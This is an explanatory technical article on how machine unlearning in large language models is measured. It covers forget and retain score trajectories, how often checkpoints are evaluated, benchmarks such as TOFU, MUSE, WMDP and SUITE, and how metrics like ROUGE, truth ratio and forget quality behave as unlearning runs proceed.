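# Evaluation frequency and trajectories of forgetting in large language model unlearning

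## Unlearning and the two curves used to follow it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or knowledge learned from it, no longer affects the model's output, while its other abilities stay the same. For a large language model, this often involves a short extra round of training in which each update makes the unwanted material less likely to appear. A run may last only a few dozen updates. The updates change both how much of the unwanted material the model still produces and how well it performs on everything else. Researchers who measure both at intervals get two curves.

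### Knowledge, weights and training steps

Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It does this using its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes pretraining as the main phase in which a model acquires knowledge. A model "knows" the capital of Peru if it gives "Lima" a high probability after the right question, and that probability depends on many weights that also affect other answers.

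Language models seem to store much of their factual knowledge in the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) cites extensive experimental evidence for this. But models don't store facts as separate records that can be deleted like rows in a database. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to evidence that training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A", and adds that the abilities to recall and to recognise a fact emerge at different points in training. A test that asks for a fact in only one way can therefore miss knowledge that another question would reveal, whether the test measures learning or forgetting.

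Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch, a small group of examples, and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct text a low probability. For a question $q$ with an answer made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the usual loss is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes the minus sign to a plus for the examples to be forgotten.

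An epoch is one full pass through the data, which in unlearning usually means the material to forget. The number of steps in an epoch varies widely with the amount of material and the batch size. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. With their batch size of 32, an epoch over 20 authors takes 12 or 13 steps, and an epoch over 2 authors takes barely more than one. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) used a batch size of 16 on the same data, which roughly doubles the count, to 25 steps for 20 authors.

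### Why remove knowledge after training

Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. Models can reproduce personal details from their training text, such as social security numbers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European and Californian privacy laws that give people a right to have such data deleted. Maini and colleagues consider a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants to be removed from the model.

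Copyright is another concern, since a model may reproduce passages from books or newspapers. Both concerns have reached regulators and courts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

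Hazardous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons, may come from thousands of documents that nobody has listed, so removing the influence of a few of them would achieve little. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of a given set of examples, and "unlearning" for also removing the wider body of knowledge from which those examples came. *Position* (2026), a paper on overuse of the term "unlearning", argues that a model has not unlearned anything if it merely refuses certain questions or assigns a lower probability to one particular string. All of these interventions can produce a low score on the same test questions.

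### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set contains the examples or facts that the developer wants the model to lose. The retain set contains examples of what the model should keep, and developers use it in training, evaluation or both. In the textbook formulation, the retain set $D_r$ is everything in the training data $D$ that is not in the forget set $D_f$. For real requests, somebody has to decide which texts represent "this novel" or "this person". *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) found that this choice determines whether the unwanted passage becomes hard to elicit and what else the update disturbs. In its experiments, forget sets built the obvious way, by searching a training corpus for matching text, did not produce selective suppression.

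Success needs a standard, and the standard is a retrained reference: a model trained from the start without the forget set. Xu and colleagues give the strict version. Training involves randomness, so retraining yields a whole distribution of possible weights, and exact unlearning must yield the same distribution. A looser version, which Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, state as a definition, compares predictions on $m$ test inputs and asks that the average squared difference stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

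$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i) \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_u$ stands for the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ for the retrained one.

The reference also shows that the right target score on the forget set is rarely zero. In tests by Maini and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's answers about the fictitious authors scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, before it was fine-tuned on them and 0.98 afterward. Some overlap comes from ordinary phrasing and lucky guesses, so a model that scores 0.0 is doing worse than one that was never trained on the fictitious authors.

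Retraining trivially meets the standard but is rarely practical. It would repeat the whole of training for each deletion request, which Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call prohibitive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Outside auditors cannot retrain at all because they have no access to the proprietary training data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Retraining is feasible for the fictitious authors because the scale is small and the reference is only a model fine-tuned on the remaining authors. No such reference exists for a deployed model, and Qiu and colleagues restate the goal without one. The model should no longer hold the forget set's content and should preserve all other content. The two curves track these two requirements.

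Even a retrained reference is not a completely fixed point of comparison, because the result of unlearning can depend on the order in which the model learned its training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran identical unlearning on each. The copies diverged within a few updates, and the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the gap between two such copies eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one can stay close to any single reference. The result applies to methods that use only the forget set, not to those that also train on retained data.

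### The trajectory of a run

Let $\theta_t$ be the model's weights after $t$ unlearning steps, with $\theta_0$ the original model. The forget score $F(t)$ is the measured performance of $\theta_t$ on the forget set, and the retain score $R(t)$ is its measured performance on retained knowledge. A low $F$ and a high $R$ are the aim. Both have a value at every step, but the evaluator sees them only at chosen checkpoints $t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_n$, the steps at which someone saves the weights and runs the tests. The trajectory is the resulting sequence of pairs

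$$(F(t_0), R(t_0)),\ (F(t_1), R(t_1)),\ \dots,\ (F(t_n), R(t_n)).$$

The evaluation interval, $t_{i+1} - t_i$, decides how much can happen unseen between two pairs.

One can draw the scores as two curves over time or, as Maini and colleagues do, plot one against the other so that the run becomes a path across a plane. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the ideal path as leading from the original model towards the retrained reference.

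In the following invented run, scores lie between 0 and 1, and the retrained reference would score $F = 0.36$ and $R = 0.90$.

| Step | F | R | State of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Original |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Too little forgetting |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.87 | Selective forgetting |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Heavy loss of retained knowledge |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Collapse |

$F$ falls slowly at first, drops steeply between steps 10 and 20, and then keeps falling. $R$ stays roughly level until step 20 and then drops sharply. At step 10 the model still answers most questions about the forget set. At step 20 it is close to the reference on both scores. By step 40 both scores are near zero and the model produces gibberish. Gibberish contains none of the facts the model was meant to forget, so anyone who looked only at $F$ would pick step 40 as the best model of the run.

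### Selective, collateral and catastrophic forgetting

Selective forgetting is loss of the targeted knowledge with little loss of anything else, as at step 20. Collateral forgetting is loss of knowledge that the developer meant to keep and that the retrained reference would still have. The comparison with the retrained reference comes from *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), a study of image classifiers. Deleting data can lower performance on related material even when the deletion is done perfectly, by retraining, and that loss is due to the request rather than the algorithm. For example, if a model's answers about one author depended on what it learned about her brother, removing the brother would make those answers worse under any method.

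Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, use the same term more broadly, for any drop in retained performance that better forgetting causes. Their definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require a retrained model, but the losses it attributes to the algorithm include those that retraining would also have caused.

Their analysis also explains why the two curves tend to move together. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set, a small weight change $\Delta w$ changes the two losses by about $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ and $g_r \cdot \Delta w$. Unlearning requires the first change to be positive, and ideally the second is zero or negative. The more closely the gradients align, the fewer steps meet both conditions, and if the two sets were identical, no step could. Chen and colleagues derive a threshold for $g_r \cdot g_f$ beyond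 which no step of the permitted size can achieve the required forgetting without harming retained performance. Because the gradients depend on the current weights, a run can start with steps available that meet both conditions and have none after several updates.

Catastrophic forgetting is an older idea from ordinary training. *CapTrack* (2026) defines it as the degradation of earlier knowledge during training on new data, and traces the research back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. The loss is a by-product of learning something else, whereas in unlearning someone selects what to remove. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that models answered correctly before a round of further training and wrongly after it, corrected for guessing, and found mostly low to moderate losses in current practice. They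 counted question by question because an average lets a newly learned fact cancel a lost one. $R(t)$ is usually an average too, so it can hide losses in the same way.

Unlearning researchers have borrowed the term "catastrophic forgetting". *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to unlearned models that lose unrelated knowledge or emit strings of dots, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting catastrophic when forget and retain performance both drop heavily. "Collapse" is a less confusing name for the point where both scores fall and the output becomes incoherent.

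### What a final score leaves out

A second invented run also ends at $F = 0.02$ and $R = 0.04$, but its retain score falls first, to 0.60 at step 10 and 0.35 at step 20, while $F$ is still at 0.85. The first run produced a good model partway through, but the second never came close to one. The final scores alone therefore cannot show whether a better model existed earlier.

Real runs behave like this. When Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the fictitious authors, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero, while the quality of forgetting, measured as closeness to the retrained reference, improved very briefly and then dropped too. An evaluation only at the end would have shown a failure and missed the brief improvement. With two other methods, Maini and colleagues saw general performance fall drastically as forgetting improved, then gradually recover as the forgetting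 weakened. Evaluating only the last checkpoint of such a run would not reveal the reversal.

Forgetting may not build up evenly during unlearning, so it is not safe to draw a straight line between measurements taken at the start and end. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tested mixtures of the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For much of the range, the mixtures behaved like the original model, and strong forgetting appeared only past a threshold. This evidence is indirect because the mixtures lie on a straight line between the two sets of weights, and training does not follow that line.

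Repeating the run later may not recover the missing part either. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared runs with and without gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that is unrelated to saved checkpoints and in principle doesn't change the result. The trajectories were entirely different, even though the random seeds and other settings were the same.

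Many researchers evaluate more than one checkpoint. *ShadowBench* (2026), for example, discards models that have collapsed or that still name the forgotten person, then keeps the one that assigns the lowest probability to the forgotten facts. On one benchmark, *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* selects its results from ten checkpoints, one per epoch. This method can only choose among saved models. If the first invented run had been saved once per 40-step epoch, the collapsed model at step 40 would have been available, but the good one at step 20 would not.

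## What benchmarks measure at each checkpoint

An unlearning benchmark provides the questions and scoring rules used to give each checkpoint a forget score and a retain score. Researchers have not settled on a single benchmark. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 and sorted their measures of remaining knowledge into ten categories. The choice of measure affects the shape of the trajectory. Some measures change with every update, others stay flat until the model's answer changes, and several give a ruined model a perfect forget score.

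### Four benchmarks from 2024

The TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues wanted every fact about these authors to come from fine-tuning, so that nothing in pretraining could help a model answer. A pilot with 50 authors fell short because GPT-4, which chose the details, kept using "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in book titles and put many of the births in 1975. For the final version, the researchers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in the prompt and drew title words from real books. The three forget splits cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. The three retain sets cover other fictitious authors, real authors and general facts, in order of increasing distance from the forget set. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40, 200 or 400 forget questions, depending on the split, and 400,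 100 and 117 questions for the three retain sets.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. Its News corpus consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that the model never sees. In its Books corpus, the Harry Potter novels are the forget set and fan-wiki pages about the series are the retain set. The benchmark measures verbatim memorisation, knowledge memorisation, privacy leakage and loss of utility. It also tests how the results change as the forget set grows and as deletion requests arrive one after another. Later work, such as *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), often skips the tests of larger forget sets and successive requests. Of the eight methods tested in *MUSE*, most reduced both kinds of memorisation to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

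In both benchmarks, researchers first fine-tune a model on the material it will later forget, so they can also train a reference model without that material. WMDP and RWKU start from released models, so they have no such reference. WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its forget sets are papers and documents, so the training text differs in form from the test questions. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still used the WMDP questions for the forget score and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for the retain score.

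*RWKU* (2024) tests whether a model can forget 200 famous people. It has 13,131 forget questions, of which 6,984 are adversarial prompts designed to get around superficial suppression, and 11,379 questions about neighbour knowledge. It supplies no forget or retain text, so developers must find or generate their own. The baseline methods damaged neighbour knowledge as they removed the target knowledge.

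### Answer probability and text overlap

The most direct forget score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain many tokens, so TOFU adjusts for length:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|} = e^{-\ell},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\ell$ is the average loss per token defined earlier. This score changes slightly with every update, so it gives a smooth curve and registers forgetting before the model's written answers change. It levels off near zero. A rise in loss from 0.1 to 1 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.37, but a rise from 5 to 10 lowers it only from 0.007 to 0.00005, which is invisible on an ordinary plot. The curve can therefore look finished while the weights are still moving quickly. A collapsed model gives the correct answer almost no probability and gets a perfect forget score.

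ROUGE-L recall works on the text that the model writes. If $\hat{a}$ is the model's answer and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\hat{a}, a)}{|a|},$$

with $|a|$ now counted in words. TOFU has the model write its single most likely token at each position. An update that lowers the right token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the text unchanged, but a slightly larger one may put another token on top and redirect the rest of the sentence. Each question's score therefore moves in jumps. Averaging smooths them, but in the 1% split, with its 40 questions, one answer can still move the average by 0.025.

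ROUGE also counts matching words that have nothing to do with the fact. If the correct answer is "Her first novel came out in 1975" and the model writes 1962, the score is still 6/7, or 0.86. In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for unlearning experiments, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) warn that TOFU's wordy answers are prone to this problem. Gibberish matches almost none of the words, so it scores close to zero, well below the retrained reference.

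MUSE uses ROUGE in two ways. For verbatim memorisation, the evaluator gives the model the opening of a forget passage and compares its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\, x_{[l+1:]}\big),$$

where $x_{[:l]}$ is the first $l$ tokens of the passage and $f$ is the model. For knowledge memorisation, or KnowMem, the evaluator asks questions about the text and averages the ROUGE scores of the answers. The same average on retain questions is MUSE's utility score. Answers in MUSE are often a single word, so each question is close to right or wrong and the curve moves in larger jumps than TOFU's.

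Two stricter measures ask how much of an answer the model can reproduce exactly. Exact memorisation supplies the true answer up to each position and counts how often the model's top choice is the correct next token. Extraction strength asks how much of the answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest without error:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k : f([x, y_{\le k}]) = y_{>k}\},$$

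where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer and $k$ is the number of answer tokens supplied. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model needs the first two, which gives an extraction strength of 0.8. If an update changes only its choice for the ninth token, the evaluator must now supply nine tokens, and the score falls to 0.1. Exact memorisation falls by only 0.1 after the same update. Extraction strength is thus very jumpy on a single question, and it reaches zero when the model gets the last token wrong. A collapsed model scores zero on it and close to zero on exact memorisation, so neither measure can tell collapse from good unlearning.

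### Comparing a checkpoint with a model that never learned

TOFU's truth ratio compares correct and incorrect answers instead of looking at the correct one alone. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of each correct answer and five false answers $\hat{a}$ in the same style. The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

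If the model gives the paraphrased correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the false answers an average of 0.05, the false-to-true ratio is 0.25, so the model still favours the truth. If unlearning lowers both probabilities by a factor of ten, the ratio remains 0.25. The ratio therefore detects knowledge that the model no longer states but still ranks above the alternatives.

The truth ratio changes smoothly and has no upper limit. It is about 1 for a model that gives true and false answers similar probabilities, and higher for one that has learned to favor false answers. A score of about 1 doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the fact from a broken one that gives all the answers equally low probabilities. Late in a run, the ratio can become erratic because it divides one tiny probability by another. Dorna and colleagues use a rescaled form, the paraphrase's share of the combined probability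 of the true and false answers, which lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the model has retained the fact.

Forget quality compares the whole spread of truth ratios with that of the retrained reference. For each model, let $G(x)$ be the fraction of forget questions with a truth ratio of at most $x$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two curves,

$$D = \max_x \lvert G_u(x) - G_r(x) \rvert,$$

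where $u$ stands for the unlearned model and $r$ for the retrained one. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With $n$ questions and a small p-value, $p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$, which has two consequences for a trajectory.

The p-value greatly exaggerates changes in the underlying gap. With 400 questions, narrowing the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the p-value from about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ to 0.04. Researchers therefore usually plot its logarithm, but even that curve can rise sharply within a few steps while the gap shrinks steadily.

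The p-value also depends on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.40 in the 1% split, which has 40 questions, but $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in the 10% split, which has 400. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* describes forgetting 1% of the authors as fairly straightforward, because every method came close to the reference within one epoch. Forgetting looks easy in this split partly because the test can hardly detect a gap below 0.3 with so few questions. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between the models, which doesn't show that they match.

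Forget quality peaks when the model most resembles the reference model, then falls if unlearning continues. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* reports this pattern in some runs on the 10% split, where later updates lowered the score after it had reached its ceiling. Forget quality is therefore better than raw probability at exposing a collapsed model, which would pass only if its truth ratios happened to be distributed like the reference model's.

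Privacy leakage also has a best value partway along the run. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's probabilities whether a passage was in its training data. MUSE measures how well such an attack separates forget passages from holdout passages, using the AUC, a score that is 0.5 when the attack does no better than chance:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

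Lee and colleagues read a negative value as too little unlearning and a positive value as too much. (These signs assume that the AUC rises as the forget passages become less familiar than the holdout ones.) Too much unlearning is a failure because an abnormally low probability for a passage also reveals that it was deleted. A run starts well below the ideal value of zero, passes through it and can end far above it, so evaluations spaced far apart may capture only the two failures. On the News corpus, *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80% for its own method and more than 100% for both negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

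PrivLeak is noisy. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the attack behind it can give quite different results on different random samples of passages. Like forget quality, PrivLeak requires a retrained reference model.

### How retain scores combine

TOFU's retain score, called model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability, ROUGE and truth-ratio scores on each of the three sets of retain questions. TOFU converts the truth ratio to $\max(0, 1 - R_{\text{truth}})$ so that higher is better. Low values dominate a harmonic mean. If eight of the nine numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30. A sudden fall in model utility may come from a single component, such as ROUGE on the other fictitious authors, while the model still answers general questions well. Plotting the nine numbers separately would show which one fell.

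*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) combines model utility and forget quality by taking their harmonic mean, so a model must do well on both to score highly. The combined score is convenient for ranking, but it also swings sharply when the p-value behind forget quality does.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

On WMDP, the evaluator takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, out of four, as its answer. Guessing yields 25%, so the forget score levels off there. A score well below 25% would suggest that the model still encodes the right answers but gives them low probability. Answers to individual questions flip between right and wrong, but across all 3,668 questions the sampling error near 25% is only about 0.7 percentage points, so the average gives a fairly smooth curve. A collapsed model also scores about 25%, which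 counts as perfect forgetting. Evaluators use MMLU to detect the collapse, because the MMLU score should fall towards 25% as well.

Both tests can miss partial damage. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B with WMDP's biology questions and scored each model in both formats. On the forget side, they measured whether open answers implied the correct one. For retained ability, they added tests of instruction following and school mathematics, both of which require the model to write.

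Models with the same multiple-choice forget score could differ greatly in what they wrote. Two of the methods were NPO and RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction. In one example, both methods led the model to choose a wrong option, which counts as successful forgetting, but the model produced nonsense when it had to write an answer. The two methods also had similar multiple-choice retain scores, but NPO did much worse on the written tasks.

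Multiple-choice tests can also make an unlearning method look worse than it is. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer, looked no better than the gradient-ascent methods on MMLU but stayed close to the original model on the written tasks. Methods that teach refusal also had poor multiple-choice forget scores, plausibly because "I don't know" is not one of the options.

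Open answers only partly fix the problem on forget tasks, because a model that writes nonsense will not imply the correct answer and so still appears to have forgotten. Open-answer retain tasks expose the damage better. Fan and colleagues compared finished models, so their results do not show when in a run the two formats start to give different results.

### Shared facts, missing questions and rephrasing

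A news article that someone wants deleted may report facts that also appear in Wikipedia, but the 2024 benchmarks mostly treat the forget and retain sets as separate bodies of knowledge. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test unlearning when the two sets overlap. Its five documents, each written in a different style, describe 120 fictitious professors. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more of its own. When a developer deletes one document, the model should lose that document's wording and the facts about its 12 unique professors but keep the facts about the shared 60.

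A retrained reference model came close to the goal of losing the unique facts and keeping the shared ones, scoring 5.2 out of 100 on the unique facts and 98.3 on the shared ones. The nine unlearning configurations scored between 24.3 and 55.1 on the unique facts, so they forgot too few of them, and between 33.5 and 74.0 on the shared facts, so they forgot too many. Their general ability scores stayed close to the reference model's 40.6, ranging from 35.8 to 40.3, so using general ability as the retain score would have missed most of the collateral forgetting.

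The forget scores also conflicted on whether the run had gone too far or not far enough. After gradient ascent, the overlap with the deleted document's wording was already too low, at 0.22 compared with the reference's 0.35, but the score on unique facts was still too high, at 24.3, almost five times the reference's.

DUSK also shows how the evaluation interval can affect a comparison. To compare methods at similar levels of retained knowledge, Jeung and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score on facts unique to the other documents fell below 70. Because they checked once per epoch, the runs stopped at scores from 50.7 to 69.6, so some methods had lost much more retained knowledge than others when they were compared.

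A benchmark may also have too few questions. MUSE uses 100 questions to test knowledge of its News forget set, which has 0.8 million tokens. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents LUCID, a system that converts the text into a knowledge graph, a network of simple facts such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". LUCID found 24,763 facts in the News forget set and 41,123 in the Books one. MUSE's questions covered 0.78% of the News facts and 7.11% of the Books facts. LUCID removes facts that also appear in the retain text, about a third of the total, and uses a language model to write roughly four questions about each of the rest. This produces 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books.

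The researchers emphasise how many more remembered answers LUCID, their test, finds than MUSE. On News, the original model gave 33 fully correct answers to MUSE's questions and 4,688 to LUCID's, but most of that difference comes from LUCID having nearly 700 times as many questions. The change after unlearning is more informative. With gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text, the MUSE count fell 45%, from 33 to 18, while the LUCID count fell 21%, from 4,688 to 3,702. Unlearning looked about twice as effective on MUSE, though some of the gap may be chance because MUSE has only 100 questions.

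Jiang and colleagues also found that leaving in the overlapping facts raised ROUGE scores on the forget questions by 20% to 26%, so the models seemed to have forgotten less than they had. The automatic extraction is imperfect. In a manual check, 76% of the sampled News facts and 61% of the Books facts matched the source text.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also varies the form of the questions. Its benchmark, SUITE, covers four real topics with 25 facts each. For the Challenger disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming it. Each question has 15 rewordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers reveals it.

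The retain questions cover 16 levels of closeness to the topic, starting with other facts about the same shuttle. Others share only the sentence form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, or only a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep.

Peleg and colleagues used a version of LKF, an older question set, to train a small Llama model to forget the disaster, and then tested the model on SUITE. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed.

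| Method | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | All forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |

RMU appears to have removed nearly everything when tested only on direct questions, but it has removed nothing once all the forms count. Better training questions helped most methods. With SUITE's own training set, NPO's figure for all forms fell from 96 to 12, but RMU's stayed at 100.

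A rising retain curve can reflect practice on the test questions while the model is losing related knowledge. The older evaluation tested the model on the same retain questions it had practised during unlearning, and NPO's score on them rose from 27.7 to 76.5. On unseen questions at a similar distance from the topic, its score fell from 36.0 to 20.8.

Under SUITE's strict rule, a fact counts as known until the model fails all of its roughly 45 rewordings, so the forget score stays high for longer than an average across rewordings would. The score then falls in steps of four percentage points, one for each forgotten fact. At every checkpoint, the model must write more than 1,100 answers per topic for the forget questions alone.

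### Testing the measures themselves

Because the measures disagree, researchers need a way to judge them. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures on TOFU's 10% split, using one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. They have released the more than 450 models they used.

Their first test, faithfulness, evaluates how well a measure distinguishes models that have learned the forget set from models that have not. They trained 30 models on the forget facts, some as question-answer pairs, some as paraphrases and some as biographies. They trained another 30 on similar text without those facts, such as false answers or biographies of celebrities. Faithfulness is the AUC for separating the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

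The second test, robustness, asks whether a good forget score survives changes to the model. Dorna and colleagues drew on about 400 unlearned models and kept those that seemed to have forgotten and had lost no more than 20% of their utility. They then compressed some to 4-bit precision, which adds no knowledge, so the forget score should not rise. Separately, they trained models on the forget set again for one epoch, after which an unlearned model should regain the facts no faster than the retrained reference learns them. If $m$ is a measure's score and $\Delta$ its rise after this relearning, the two robustness scores are

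$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}}, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retrained}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}}, 1\right).$$

The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness through harmonic means. The results for seven of the measures were as follows.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
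| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength did best overall, although it is among the measures that fluctuate most on a single question. The truth ratio was the most faithful but did poorly after relearning. Membership inference separated the two groups well, but its result often changed after compression, which is a reason for caution about PrivLeak.

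These results provide little evidence about the end of a trajectory. In the faithfulness test, the models without the forget facts were undamaged and had never learned them, and the robustness test excluded badly damaged models. A measure could therefore score well on both tests and still count collapse as forgetting. The faithfulness test also compares models that learned the facts with models that did not, so it does not show how well a measure tracks partial forgetting midway through a run.

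Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Gradient difference came last, with a score of 0.009, but rose to first, with 0.87, when they left out privacy. Its forgetting score of 0.97 was far above the target of 0.31 set by the retrained reference, and only the privacy score penalised this overshoot. Yet they had tuned every method on forgetting and utility alone, because privacy scores require a retrained reference.

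## How the unlearning objective shapes the curves

Most unlearning methods minimise a loss of the form

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta),$$

where $L_f$ falls as the model loses the forget set, $L_r$ is usually the ordinary loss on retained text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retained text counts. The methods differ mainly in $L_f$. For several of the best-known ones, the gradient of $L_f$ is $w \nabla \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer or token to be forgotten and $w$ is a weight that can change during the run. The weight controls how hard an update pushes on something the model has already lost. That largely decides whether the curves level off or keep falling.

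### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, so the weight on the gradient of $\log p$ is always 1. Since $\log p$ falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, the loss has no minimum for the run to converge to.

A model computes its probabilities from logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $p$ here is the full list of probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Ordinary training brings the two lists together, so the gradient shrinks towards zero and learning slows down, whereas gradient ascent moves them apart. The gradient for the correct token's logit has size $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability. This size is 0.05 when the probability is 0.95, 0.5 when it is 0.5, and 0.99 when it is 0.01. Gradient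 ascent therefore starts slowly on well-memorised text, speeds up as the model forgets it, and changes the logits most for tokens the model has already forgotten.

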